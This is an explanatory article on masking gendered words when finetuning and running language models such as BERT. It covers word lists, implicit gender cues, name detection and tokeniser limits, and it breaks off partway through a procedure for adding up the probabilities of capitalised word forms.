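# Masking Gendered Words When Finetuning and Running Language Models

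## What it means to mask gendered words, and why it is done

Masking gendered words means hiding words such as "she", "husband" and "actress" from a language model so that it cannot read a person's gender directly from the text. A language model is a program that has learned to predict words from a very large amount of writing. Gendered words state a person's gender by their meaning or form, and most are pronouns, titles and family words.

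Researchers mask gendered words for two largely unrelated reasons. Some want a model to predict something else about a person, such as their occupation, without gender affecting the prediction. Others want to find out which gender a model defaults to, so they mask the word that reveals the gender and have the model fill in the blank.

Take an invented biography:

> Mrs Adeyemi is a nurse. She trained in Leeds and works nights in intensive care. Her husband runs a bakery, and on Sundays she teaches ballet.

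With its gendered words masked, it becomes:

> [MASK] Adeyemi is a nurse. [MASK] trained in Leeds and works nights in intensive care. [MASK] [MASK] runs a bakery, and on Sundays [MASK] teaches ballet.

Masking has removed five words. They include "husband" because most readers would infer the nurse's gender from it, even though it states only the baker's.

### How a language model handles the biography

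Before a model can process the text, a program called the tokeniser splits it into tokens. Each token is a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a Google model that much of the masking research relies on, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. "She" is a single token, while an uncommon surname may be split into several.

The symbol [MASK] is an extra entry in that vocabulary, the mask token, and it marks a position whose content is hidden. It comes from BERT's original training. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the model on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia using a method called masked language modelling. They picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, hid most of them, and had the model predict the originals from the text on both sides. For each picked position, the model assigns a probability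 to every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the right token more probable. If "She" in the second sentence of the biography is picked, "Mrs" and "husband" make it easy to predict.

Masking gendered words uses the same method, but selects the words from a list instead of at random. "Masking" also has a wider sense here, since some researchers delete the gendered word or replace it with a different word instead of using the mask token.

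After a model's original training, researchers can mask words during finetuning, inference, or both. Finetuning is further training on a smaller dataset or a particular task, for example on biographies labelled with occupations. Inference is running the trained model on new text without changing its weights. The choice of stage matters because BERT's original training uses mask tokens, but ordinary finetuning text contains none. Devlin and colleagues reduced this mismatch during the original training by replacing 80% of the tokens chosen for prediction with the mask token, replacing 10% with a random token, and leaving 10% unchanged. Finetuning BERT on masked biographies reintroduces a token that would not normally appear at that stage.

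### Explicit words and implicit cues

Most people who read the masked biography would still guess that the nurse is a woman. Nursing and ballet are both more common among women than men, though neither is gendered by definition, and a model trained on human writing can learn this pattern. Hobbies, family details and turns of phrase can suggest gender in the same way.

The literature therefore separates explicit from implicit cues, though papers don't always draw the line in the same place. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) counted as explicit any information that makes it possible to determine gender, such as first names and gendered pronouns. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026) added titles and kinship terms. First names are an awkward case because, although they usually signal gender, they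 do so by custom rather than by meaning, and many are given to both women and men.

The recommendation letters give the clearest examples of implicit cues. Alexander and colleagues took 8,992 letters written for applicants to an American anaesthesiology residency, neutralised the explicitly gendered words, trained classifiers to guess the applicant's gender from the remaining text, and examined which words influenced the guesses. "Humanitarian", "delightful" and "children" pointed towards women, while "military", "combat" and "humble" pointed towards men. These words are weak cues at best. The most accurate classifier was right about 63% of the time, and always answering "man" would have scored higher, because 69% of the letters concerned men.

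Linguistic style can also signal gender. *It's How You Ask* (2026) independently varied the style of a prompt and an instruction to sign off under a common man's or woman's name. Style changed the models' behaviour more than the name did, which suggests that removing names and pronouns may leave much of the problem in place. However, a name in a sign-off is a rather weak explicit cue, so the result may not hold for text full of "she" and "her".

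The distinction concerns what a word means, not how much it influences a model. Even an explicitly gendered word can have very little influence. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) found that in a Dutch BERT-type model, stereotypical male defaults could override cues as plain as a female pronoun.

### Hiding gender from a model that predicts something else

The best-known work of this kind is De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of occupation. They collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations, cut the opening sentence that named each person's job, and trained classifiers to predict the job from the rest. For Mrs Adeyemi, the classifier would be given the text from "She trained in Leeds" onwards, and the correct label would be "nurse". They worried that a company searching for candidates with a classifier that had learned to associate surgery with men might pass over women who are surgeons.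 So they trained each classifier twice, once with first names, pronouns and titles left in and once with them deleted, which they called "scrubbing". Scrubbing reduced the difference in how well the classifiers recognised women and men in the same job, but did not eliminate it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared scrubbing to blind orchestra auditions, in which candidates play behind a screen. The comparison draws on *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000), which studied audition records from American orchestras. Some orchestras also rolled out a carpet so that the jury would not hear a woman's shoes. Where there was no carpet, the personnel manager might ask a woman to take her shoes off and make the footsteps himself. In this analogy, deleting pronouns is like putting up the screen but leaving the sound of the shoes, because other cues to gender remain in the text.

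De-Arteaga and colleagues wrote that audition screens significantly improved gender diversity in orchestras, a stronger claim than the original evidence supports. Goldin and Rouse concluded that a screen raised a woman's chances of advancing and of winning the post, but they also reported large standard errors on some estimates and one persistent effect in the opposite direction. Critics later emphasized these weaknesses, and a commentary in The Jakarta Post, *Can blind auditions help women succeed?* (2019), accepted the criticism as fair but replied that noisy data do not show an absence of discrimination either.

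*Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities* (Parodi, Périvier and colleagues, 2024) analysed auditions at 13 French orchestras between 2001 and 2021. When juries could see the players, they tended to favour whichever sex usually plays the instrument, so a woman had better odds on the flute than on the trombone. When a screen hid the players, the pattern reversed in favour of the rarer sex. The screen made no difference on instruments with an even mix. These findings make the parallel with masking closer, because a jury that expects trombonists to be men resembles a classifier that associates surgeons with men, in that both biases follow the existing imbalance.

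An orchestra can carpet the floor to muffle a candidate's footsteps without losing any of the music, but the words that reveal gender in a biography are often also evidence of the writer's occupation. For example, a phrase about women's health hints at the writer's gender and is also good evidence that she is a midwife. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered deleting every word that correlates with gender and judged it infeasible. Alexander and colleagues doubt that anyone should want to, because removing every trace of gender can also remove experiences that a selection committee ought to hear about, and because it treats identity as something one can switch off.

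### Making the gendered word the question

The other purpose of masking a gendered word such as "she" is to have the model predict it. Emily McMilin, an independent researcher, named this the "masked gender task". *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) presents it as a special case of masked language modelling in which only explicitly gendered words are masked.

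A typical test sentence is "[MASK] was a teenager, in 1953." Nothing in it favours "he" or "she", so the task is underspecified, meaning that the input does not determine the right answer. The sentence is designed this way because real evidence about gender can hide weaker associations that the model has picked up from its training data. Without that evidence, any consistent preference has to come from those associations.

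McMilin varied the year and found that BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, gave female pronouns a higher probability as the date moved towards the present, even though women were as likely to be teenagers in 1853 as in 1953. The proposed explanation is selection. A random person born in 1801 is about equally likely to be a man or a woman, but one who has a Wikipedia page is more likely to be a man, because few women of that time had the access to resources that leads to an entry. A model trained on Wikipedia learns the relationship that holds among people with pages and applies it everywhere. In symbols, the researcher wants P(Y | X), the probability of pronoun Y given text X, but the model has learned P(Y | X, S = 1), where S = 1 means that the text was included in the training data. The correlations fit this explanation but do not prove it.

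The test sentences are artificial, but models often lack the same information in ordinary use, for instance when they translate from a language whose pronouns don't mark gender. *ProText* (2026) tested recent models on 640 short English texts. The models almost never got a person's gender wrong when the text contained a gendered pronoun, but they often supplied a gender when it contained no explicit cue.

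A masking list always misses something, and what a missed word does depends on the purpose. Suppose that "Mrs" has slipped through:

> Mrs Adeyemi said that [MASK] had just come off the night shift.

If the model's task is to predict a masked pronoun, "Mrs" elsewhere in the sentence makes the answer nearly certain. The sentence then tests whether the model can connect a title to a pronoun. A high probability for "she" doesn't show which pronoun the model would predict when a sentence leaves gender unspecified, so the researcher has to mask the title too or discard the sentence.

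If the task is to guess Mrs Adeyemi's occupation, the same leftover "Mrs" only makes some answers more likely than others, perhaps "nurse" more likely and "security guard" less. Nurses, security guards and train drivers all work nights, so her occupation remains uncertain. One missed word may not change a single prediction, but over thousands of biographies these small effects add up to the bias that masking was supposed to prevent.

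Implicit cues make one pronoun more likely without making the other wrong. In "The nurse said that [MASK] had just come off the night shift", for example, the word "nurse" makes "she" more likely than "he". The prediction task remains underspecified, and researchers who study occupational stereotypes leave words like "nurse" in on purpose.

A gendered word elsewhere in the text gives away a masked pronoun only if both refer to the same person. McMilin's *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022) compares two sentences that both begin "The doctor told the man that [MASK] would be". One ends "on vacation next week", so the pronoun refers to the doctor, whose gender is not stated. The other ends "at risk without the vaccination", so the pronoun refers to the man. McMilin then put different dates in front of each sentence. In the large version of RoBERTa, the probability of a female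 pronoun moved by 14 percentage points between the earliest and latest dates in the vacation sentence, and by 0.1 points in the vaccination sentence. The model relied on the date only where the text left the pronoun's gender open, even though "man" appeared in both sentences. McMilin's *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022) later extended the comparison to models as recent as GPT-4 Turbo Preview, with less consistent results.

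### Two genders, usually read off pronouns

Nearly all of this work treats gender as binary. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), a thesis that reviews 304 papers on gender bias in language processing, found that most of those papers do so. The review covers papers only up to mid-2021, but most studies of masking since then have also treated gender as binary. McMilin's word list has a male column and a female column. The recommendation letters came with the applicants' own statement of gender, for which the only options on record were "male" and "female".

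De-Arteaga and colleagues had no such statement, so they inferred gender from the pronouns in each biography. They reasoned that people usually write their own online biographies, in the third person, so the pronouns are probably the ones they chose. This method takes little effort, which makes a dataset of several hundred thousand people possible. It takes the gender label from the same words that the researcher then hides. De-Arteaga and colleagues call the two-way split a simplification that erases people who do not fit it.

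The usual word lists omit "they", and the usual labels have no category for someone whose biography uses it, so a study can neither mask that person's gender nor measure how a model treats them. There is reason to think that models treat such people worse. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that models consistently perform worse on non-binary pronouns than on "he" and "she". *ProText*, one of the few tests to include texts with "they" and texts with no pronouns, found that models commonly assigned the person a gender in both.

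## Choosing which words to mask

There is no standard list of gendered words. Published lists range from eleven words to more than a thousand, largely because researchers wrote them for different purposes, some unrelated to masking.

### The lists in use

De-Arteaga and colleagues used the shortest list. They deleted three titles ("Ms", "Mrs" and "Mr"), four male pronouns ("he", "him", "his" and "himself") and the four female counterparts ("she", "her", "hers" and "herself"), along with the first name of each biography's subject. They kept family words, so in the invented biography of Mrs Adeyemi, this list would remove every pronoun but the classifier could still read "husband runs a bakery".

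McMilin used twelve pairs:

| Kind of word | Pairs, male form first |
|---|---|
| Family and partners | brother/sister, father/mother, husband/wife, boyfriend/girlfriend |
| General words | man/woman, men/women, male/female |
| Occupation | actor/actress |
| Pronouns | he/she, him/her, his/her, himself/herself |

"Her" appears twice, so the table has 23 different words. McMilin chose them mostly for convenience, since each is a single token for both BERT and RoBERTa. The table leaves out "boy" and "girl", "son" and "daughter", "hers", every title, every name, and every plural except "men" and "women".

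The gaps in the list don't affect McMilin's test sentences, because their template contains no other gendered words. They matter more in the finetuning data, about 105,000 Wikipedia biographies and 320,000 Reddit posts, where McMilin expected some gendered words to go unmasked. McMilin also used the list to select this data, keeping only texts with at least one listed word.

For their recommendation letters, Alexander and colleagues combined two longer lists. The first has 685 terms and comes from *Gender Bias in BERT* (Jentzsch and Turan, 2023), which tested whether models rate a film review differently when the genders of the people in it are changed. It expands a list of 218 gender-specific words from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), an early study of stereotypes in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. The second comes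 from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which sorted words into male, female and neutral by their definitions in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019) reused that list and gives its size as 223 words for each gender.

Together the two lists have at most 1,131 entries, and fewer after duplicates are removed. They include words that a shorter list would leave out, such as "fraternity" and "sorority". A letter that calls the applicant president of a sorority reveals her gender even if it uses no pronouns.

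Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From Showgirls to Performers*, compiled a list of 692 needlessly gendered nouns, each paired with a neutral alternative. They searched 200 million tokens of web text for words that begin or end in "man", "woman", "boy" or "girl", or end in "manship" or "womanship". The list includes "spokesman", "showgirl" and "man-crush" but no pronouns or family words, so on its own it would leave Mrs Adeyemi's biography unchanged. To cover words the list missed, they added a second list, which has words such as "waitress", and a separate program for pronouns.

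Longer lists exist. *OSCaR* (2020), on removing bias from word embeddings, draws on one with 1,425 gendered words.

### How much each extension covers

Jentzsch and Turan published how many times each of their terms occurs, so one can estimate what a shorter list would miss. The terms that occur at least ten times account for 298,180 occurrences. Of the other 404 terms, 221 never occur and 183 occur at most nine times each, so they could add at most 1,647 occurrences.

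| Words masked | Occurrences | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| he, she, his, her, him, hers | 156,800 | 52.6% |
| the same, plus himself and herself | 159,872 | 53.6% |
| the same, plus Mr and Ms | 163,036 | 54.7% |
| McMilin's 23 words | 203,579 | 68.3% |
| McMilin's words, plus boy, girl, son and daughter | 219,035 | 73.5% |
| every term counted | 298,180 | 100% |

Pronouns alone account for just over half. "He" occurs 46,634 times and "his" 34,475, while "wife" occurs 2,858 times and "husband" 1,658, which together add only 1.5%. Outside the pronouns, "man" adds the most, with 11,656 occurrences. Nouns of the kind that Bartl and Leavy collected, such as "cowboy" and "chairman", together add about half a percent.

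The third row is De-Arteaga and colleagues' list without "Mrs", a word with no published count. Either "Mrs" occurs fewer than ten times, which is very unlikely given that "Mr" occurs 2,439 times, or it was left out of a list of 685 terms.

These counts may not come only from the 25,000 IMDb user reviews that Jentzsch and Turan describe. "Mom" outnumbers "mother", and "hubby" occurs 994 times, which looks more like social media than film reviews. The study's code, which the GitHub user sciphie published as *bias-bert*, prepares Twitter data as well as the reviews, so the totals may include tweets. The percentages are best read as rough figures for informal English.

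The counts would be different in other text. "Spokesman" occurs 44,004 times in Bartl and Leavy's web text, but Jentzsch and Turan count it fewer than ten times.

A second calculation avoids the doubt about tweets because it uses results for the 25,000 reviews themselves. Jentzsch and Turan made a male and a female version of each review by swapping the listed terms, then compared the scores that a model gave the two. A review with nothing to swap gets the same score twice. About 8,700 reviews did so when only pronouns were swapped, and about 4,240 when the full list was swapped. (Their table prints these numbers under the heading for positive differences, but they match the reported averages only if they count differences of zero.) So about 65% of reviews contain a pronoun and 83% contain some listed term. Masking only pronouns would leave unchanged the 18% of reviews, about 4,460, that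 contain a listed term but no pronoun.

The choice of list also affects how biased a model appears, so two studies with different lists can report different amounts of bias for the same model. For the standard-sized BERT, the average gap between the two versions of a review, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0025 with pronouns, 0.0037 with a set of 17 mostly unambiguous pairs and 0.0056 with the full list. Part of that increase may arise simply because a longer list changes more of the text.

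### Words that a list misses

A list of dictionary forms misses plurals, contractions and misspellings. The plurals missing from McMilin's list, such as "brothers" and "wives", make up another 3% of Jentzsch and Turan's total, and "actors" accounts for nearly half of that.

The usual remedy is a regular expression, a type of search pattern. The pattern `\bhusbands?\b` matches a word boundary, the letters "husband", an optional "s" and another word boundary. It finds "husband", "husbands" and the first seven letters of "husband's", but not "husbandry". The boundaries matter most for short words, because a plain search for "he" would also match "the" and "teacher". Alexander and colleagues used such patterns to catch "she's", "husband." and "mothers!". Irregular plurals such as "men" and "wives" need their own entries.

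Stripping punctuation first can undo this. If the apostrophe is deleted without leaving a space, "she's" becomes "shes", and the pattern for "she" no longer matches. Jentzsch and Turan stripped punctuation, so their count for "mothers" may include "mother's".

Misspellings are harder to mask because nobody can list them all in advance. Bartl and Leavy's search found "camerman" and "sopkesman", which they discarded because they were compiling a vocabulary. Someone who wants to hide gender should keep such forms on the list of words to mask, because a reader can understand "sopkesman" and a model may too. One misspelling, "spokewoman", remained after two rounds of their checks and occurred 19 times in the sample.

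### Words that a list should not catch

Searching by spelling also finds words unrelated to gender. Bartl and Leavy had to remove "German", "ramen", "boycott" and the surname Zimmerman. They accepted words beginning with "man" only when a hyphen followed, to avoid "manager" and "mandate". They then looked up each candidate in BabelNet, an online dictionary, and read through the rest. Just over half of the 663 words that passed the first check also passed the other two.

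Searching by definition has the same problem. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* looked for dictionary entries that mention a word such as "female" or "husband". The search caught "mating", which doesn't indicate anyone's gender, because its definition mentions a male and a female.

Other words are gendered in only one sense. "Nursing" a baby implies a woman, while nursing as a profession does not. "Miss" is gendered as a title but not as a verb. Capital letters help distinguish some of these senses, but many researchers convert text to lower case first, so a search for "Ms" also deletes the degree from "an MS in nursing". Jentzsch and Turan classified each word by its more frequent meaning, or left it out when they could not decide. The 2016 study treated doubtful words as neutral. That suits a vocabulary of gendered words, but when the aim is to hide gender, it is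 often safer to mask doubtful words, because masking an extra word usually does less harm than leaving in one that reveals gender.

However, Jentzsch and Turan's list includes "god", which occurs more often than "husband" and "wife" combined, and "guys", which people often say to mixed groups. It also includes "count", "giant" and "host". Those five words occur 15,456 times in total, the same as "boy", "girl", "son" and "daughter" combined. A long list can therefore add as much noise as useful coverage, so a high share in the table above doesn't by itself mean that a list is good.

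Even an unambiguously gendered word may refer to someone other than the person whose gender is to be hidden. In a recommendation letter that reads "My wife and I had the applicant to dinner", "wife" does not indicate the applicant's gender. In "Her mother was a surgeon", "her" indicates the daughter's gender but "mother" does not. A word list cannot make this distinction, because it matches words without identifying whom they refer to. A coreference resolution program, which links each mention to a person, can try, but if it links a word to the wrong person, the word may be wrongly masked or wrongly kept.

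How much these false hits matter depends on the purpose of the masking. When the model predicts an occupation, masking the mention of the letter-writer's wife only removes a little context. When the model has to predict the masked word itself, every false hit produces a bad question. Masking "god" and asking the model for a gender measures nothing of interest, and masking "wife" tests the model on the wrong person's gender. A researcher can avoid this by keeping two lists, a long one of words to hide and a short one of words to predict.

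McMilin's later work has a short list of the second kind. It counts only "he", "him", "his" and "male" against "she", "her" and "female", each with and without a capital letter.

"Her" can correspond to either "him" or "his". "They promoted her" becomes "They promoted him", but "her career" becomes "his career". Similarly, "his" can become "her" or "hers". This is a problem for researchers who swap genders using a table of pairs, because the table lists only one counterpart for each word and will sometimes produce "him career". A program that identifies each word's grammatical role can usually determine the right counterpart. Researchers who delete the word or replace it with a mask token avoid the problem.

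Some word pairs work in only one direction. Jentzsch and Turan changed "lesbian" to "gay" in their male versions but did not change "gay" to "lesbian" in the female ones, because "gay" applies to women too. "Lady" could become "gentleman" or "lord", so they chose the more likely option or picked one at random.

### Finding names

No fixed list can hold every name. De-Arteaga and colleagues didn't need one because they already knew the name of each biography's subject, having found the biographies by searching for two capitalised words followed by "is a" and a job title. Deleting only the subject's name leaves other people's names in the text, so a husband's first name would remain in "She and Tunde live in Leeds". It can also delete ordinary words when the name is one like Will, Mark or Grace.

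In most other text, a program has to find the names first. Named entity recognition does this with a model trained on text with the names of people, places and organisations marked by hand. The model learns from spelling, capital letters and surrounding words, so it can recognise a name it has never seen. It is less reliable for names unlike those in its training text.

In *Bias Aware AI*, Saran and George replaced each subject's name in Wikipedia biographies and New York Times obituaries with "This person". They found the names with the recogniser in spaCy, a free language-processing library. When spaCy found no name, they replaced the first two words of the text, reasoning that such texts nearly always open with the name.

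The fallback works for "Alice Brown was born in Leeds". In "Ludwig van Beethoven was born in Bonn" it would leave the surname unmasked, and in "Dr Maria Brown" it would mask only the title and first name. spaCy itself often missed multi-part and non-Western names. Saran and George then had LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, predict each person's gender from the altered texts and explain its prediction. About 21% of 1,200 sampled explanations relied on leftover names, including one that relied on the surname Saldivar. A model's explanation is weak evidence of what caused its prediction, but these explanations do show that some names remained in the texts.

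These failures affect some groups more than others. If a recogniser misses Nigerian or Spanish names more often than English ones, masking hides gender less reliably for people with those names, and an average over the whole dataset conceals the difference.

Names of organisations need a separate decision. Bartl and Leavy left all named entities unchanged, which makes sense for neutral rewriting because surnames should stay the same. If the goal is to hide gender, the same rule would leave the name of a women's college in an applicant's letter, which could reveal the applicant's gender.

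### "They" and newer pronouns

The usual lists include "he" and "she" but not "they", so a model can pick out the biography of someone who uses "they" because its pronouns are still visible. Masking every "they" removes this difference but also masks the plural "they", which doesn't indicate gender, as in "The nurses said they were tired". Telling the two uses apart requires coreference resolution or a human reader.

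Neopronouns such as "xe" and "ze" are easier to search for because they have few other meanings in English. They are also rare, so adding all their forms to the list has almost no downside. The main risk is leaving some forms out, since masking "xe" but not "xem" or "xyr" hides only part of the evidence.

When the model has to predict the pronoun, "they" belongs on the list of possible answers. McMilin's later list counts it as gender-neutral. Most of the models tested gave "they" little probability, but the GPT-4 models gave it more, so a score that compares only "he" with "she" leaves out a growing share of the probability.

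Not every model treats "they" as neutral, either. When Saran and George replaced gendered pronouns with "they", LLaMA-2 treated the word as a sign that the person was a man in about 12% of the sampled explanations.

### Building and auditing a list

The published lists are good raw material, but their gaps and false hits depend on the text. A workable procedure is:

1. Write down whose gender to hide, and whether the model will predict something else or the masked word itself. In the second case, keep the short list of words to predict separate from the long list of words to hide.
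2. Begin with every form of every pronoun, including "hers", "themself" and the neopronouns, and add all the titles. Then add the family words and gendered nouns from the longer published lists.
3. Search the actual corpus for nouns that begin or end in "man", "woman", "boy" or "girl". Count every candidate, so that checking time goes to the words that occur most.
4. Add plurals and common misspellings, and write the patterns with word boundaries. Run them on the original text, before any step that strips punctuation or capital letters.
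5. For each frequent word, read about 50 hits in context. If most have nothing to do with a person's gender, drop the word or restrict the pattern, for example to "Miss" followed by a capitalised name.
6. Handle names separately. Use known names where the data supplies them and a recogniser elsewhere, then check a sample of names from each of the languages and regions in the corpus.
7. Mask a random sample of documents and have two people independently mark every gendered word or name that remains.
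8. Report the misses by document as well as by word. If 200 biographies contain 1,000 gendered words and the list hides 950, it has caught 95% of them. But if the 50 misses fall in 40 different biographies, one person in five is still exposed.
9. Repeat steps 4 to 8 on fresh documents until the misses are rare enough for the purpose. A clean sample does not prove a clean corpus: with no misses in n documents, the true share of documents with a miss could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 300 documents, that is 1%.
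10. Publish the final list with its patterns, its counts and the name of the corpus, so that others can work out what it covers.

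## How the tokeniser limits which words can be masked

A masking list contains words, but each mask token replaces a single token. This makes no difference for "she", which BERT's tokeniser keeps whole. The tokeniser may split a longer or rarer word into several tokens, which complicates masking, especially when the model has to predict the hidden word.

### How tokenisers split words

BERT's tokeniser uses WordPiece, while RoBERTa and the GPT models use byte-pair encoding. Both build a vocabulary from a large sample of text. They start with single characters and repeatedly merge two neighbouring pieces into a longer one until the vocabulary reaches a set size. This leaves common words whole and rare words split into pieces.

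The two methods choose their merges differently. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, from the company that maintains a widely used library of language models, illustrates this with a tiny corpus: "hug" (10 occurrences), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). Byte-pair encoding merges the most frequent pair. Here that is "u" followed by "g", which occurs 20 times, so "ug" enters the vocabulary first. WordPiece gives each pair a score instead:

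score = count of the pair ÷ (count of the first piece × count of the second piece)

The letter "u" occurs 36 times, "g" 20 times and the pair "ug" 20 times, so "ug" scores 20 ÷ (36 × 20), or about 0.028. The pair "gs" occurs only 5 times but scores 5 ÷ (20 × 5), or 0.05, because "s" never appears without "g" before it. WordPiece therefore merges "gs" first. Google never published the training code for WordPiece, so this formula is reconstructed from the research literature.

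To split a new word, WordPiece follows these steps:

1. Find the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of the word.
2. Cut it off and put "##" in front of the remainder, to show that it continues a word.
3. Repeat with the remainder until nothing is left.
4. If a remainder matches no entry, replace the whole word with a token that means "unknown".

The documentation of PaddleNLP, another software library, gives a real case: BERT's tokeniser splits "puppeteer" into "puppet" and "##eer".

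Byte-pair encoding breaks a new word into characters, then applies its merges in the order it learned them. Its results can differ from WordPiece's even when the vocabulary is the same. In an example from Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization*, WordPiece splits "hugs" into "hug" and "##s", while byte-pair encoding would produce "hu" and "##gs".

GPT-2's tokeniser applies byte-pair encoding to bytes, the numeric codes in which computers store text. Its vocabulary includes all 256 possible bytes, so it can spell out any word and needs no "unknown" token. According to Hugging Face, RoBERTa's tokeniser derives from GPT-2's.

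Neither method uses grammar or meaning, so a male form may stay whole while its rarer female counterpart is split. The risk is probably greater in languages that form female job titles with a suffix. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (Bartl, Nissim and Gatt, 2020) points out that most of its German female job titles end in "-in" and that such forms can be rare, which can affect the probability that a model gives them.

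### Why researchers prefer single-token words

McMilin found single-token words convenient because they simplify matching tokens to words. A program can compare each token in a text with a short list of token IDs, replace every match with one mask token, and store the original token as the right answer. At inference, the probability of "wife" can then be read from a single position.

Other researchers have accepted the same restriction. Bartl and colleagues measured how strongly BERT associates jobs with women and men, using job titles from American labour statistics. They shortened the titles partly to make them more likely to appear in BERT's vocabulary, so "Bookkeeping, accounting, and auditing clerks" became "bookkeeper". In *GRADIEND*, a method for changing a model's gender bias, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) had models fill a blank with a first name. They added up the probabilities of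 women's and men's names separately, counting only names that are single tokens. A vocabulary built on frequency leaves out rare names, so this measure mostly covers names common in the text used to build the vocabulary.

McMilin's list leaves out "boy", "girl", "son" and "daughter", but probably not because the tokenisers split them. Bartl and colleagues replaced "son" with one mask token and looked up its probability by its vocabulary number, a method that requires BERT to keep the word whole. "Boy" and "girl" are common enough that both tokenisers very likely keep them whole too. Anyone can check a word in a few lines of Python:

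```python
from transformers import AutoTokenizer

for name in ["bert-base-uncased", "roberta-large"]:
    tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
    for word in ["boy", " boy", "Boy", " Boy"]:
        print(name, repr(word), tokenizer.tokenize(word))
```

If the tokeniser outputs a word as one piece, that form of the word is a single token. This result holds only for that tokeniser, so a word list that works for BERT needs to be rechecked before use with another model.

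### What goes wrong with several tokens

Suppose BERT's tokeniser split "stepmother" into "step" and "##mother". This split and the numbers below are invented, but the same problems arise for any word split into several tokens.

BERT's vocabulary has no entry for "stepmother", so the tokeniser splits the word into two pieces. One mask token can stand for only one of them. If a researcher replaces the whole word with one mask token, BERT may predict "mother" or "wife", but it cannot predict "stepmother".

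If the program masks only one piece of a word, the rest can reveal the answer. "[MASK] ##mother" still shows that the person is a woman. This can easily happen with BERT's original random masking, which ignored word boundaries. In *what is whole word masking in the recent bert model* on Data Science Stack Exchange, a user quotes BERT's documentation, which gives the name "Philammon" as an example. The tokeniser splits it into "phil", "##am" and "##mon", and random masking might hide only the middle piece, so most readers could guess the name from the rest.

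When a tokeniser splits a word into two pieces, replacing each piece with a mask token still shows the model how many pieces the word has. This narrows the possible answers and can reveal gender. If a tokeniser kept "stepfather" whole but split "stepmother" in two, a model could learn during finetuning that one mask token means a man and two mean a woman.

The number of mask tokens also gives BERT a clue about masked phrases. Bartl and colleagues compared BERT's probability for a word such as "son" when the job title was visible with its probability when they had masked the title. They intended the second probability as a neutral baseline. But in "My son is a medical records technician", they masked the job with three mask tokens, while a one-token job would get one. The baseline sentences therefore still contained some information about the job, though less than they would have with the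 full official titles.

Whole-word probabilities are also hard to calculate, because BERT predicts each masked position separately. Suppose that the context allows only "stepmother" and "grandfather", each with a probability of 0.5, and that both words have two pieces:

| Position | Possible pieces and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| First | "step" 0.5, "grand" 0.5 |
| Second | "##mother" 0.5, "##father" 0.5 |

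Multiplying the probabilities at the two positions gives "stepmother" a probability of 0.25, half the correct figure. It also gives 0.25 to "stepfather", which the context rules out.

A better method is to fill in "step" first and then read the probability of "##mother" with "step" in place. In this example that gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is correct. The method needs an extra run of the model for every extra piece, and BERT may give a different probability if the researcher fills in the second piece first, because its training doesn't ensure that both orders give the same result.

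Even a correct probability for "stepmother" is not directly comparable with one for "wife", because the model predicts "stepmother" with two tokens missing and "wife" with one.

### Ways round the restriction

The simplest remedy is whole-word masking, which masks every piece of a word whenever any piece is due for masking. Google later released versions of BERT that it had trained this way. In the example above, all three pieces of "Philammon" become mask tokens, but the number of mask tokens still shows how many pieces the word has, and the model still predicts each piece separately.

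Some models can fill a gap of unknown length. BART, which Facebook's researchers trained partly on damaged text, learned to replace one mask token with several tokens. A single mask token could therefore stand for "wife", "stepmother" or "mother-in-law" without revealing how many tokens the word has. BERT wasn't trained to do this, so the method requires a different model.

Letting one mask stand for a span of words also makes the results harder to interpret. McMilin tested BART and UL2, a Google model with similar training, using only their predictions for one token. Both gave gendered pronouns fairly low probabilities, perhaps partly because a span can begin with many other words. Their pronoun predictions changed less with the date in the sentence than those of BERT or GPT models, but McMilin warned that the low probabilities make this difficult to interpret.

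When the aim is only to hide gender, it is easier to replace the word in the text before the tokeniser runs. A search pattern finds "stepmother" and replaces it with one mask token, however many pieces the tokeniser would have split it into. The model's input then contains no fragment of the word and no clue to its length. Researchers can use any word list, even one with hundreds of entries, without checking the words against the tokeniser's vocabulary.

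Replacing a two-token word with a single mask does not work if the model has to predict that word, because one masked position holds only one token. The tokeniser therefore still limits which words the model can predict, even though it is easy to add more words to hide.

A researcher can avoid that limit by having the model predict a category instead of a word. McMilin finetuned models to choose between "male" and "female" at each masked position, instead of among all the entries in the vocabulary, mainly to save running time. With these labels, "stepmother" and "wife" both count as "female", however many tokens each word has. However, the model needs finetuning before it can predict these labels, so the method cannot show what an unmodified model would predict.

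### Capital letters and spaces

Even a single-token word can have several vocabulary entries. The most common version of BERT converts text to lower case, so "She" and "she" become the same token. RoBERTa's tokeniser keeps capitals and treats a preceding space as part of the token. As Hugging Face explains, it therefore encodes a word differently at the beginning of a text, where no space comes before it. The vocabulary marks the space with "Ġ", so "fox" after a space appears as "Ġfox" in an example vocabulary from the Keras documentation for *RobertaTokenizer*.

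"She" can take four forms as a token, with or without a capital and with or without a space before it. A program that masks tokens by number and lists only the lower-case form with a space would miss the word at the start of a biography or after an opening bracket or quotation mark. Replacing words before tokenisation avoids this problem if the search ignores capitals.

When the model predicts the word, the researcher has to add up the probabilities of all the forms. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, set out a procedure for this in their study of whether a stereotyped place or activity in one sentence affects the gender that a model predicts next:

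1. List the words to count, with and without capitals: "Female", "female", "She" and "she" for women, and "Male", "male", "He" and "he" for men.
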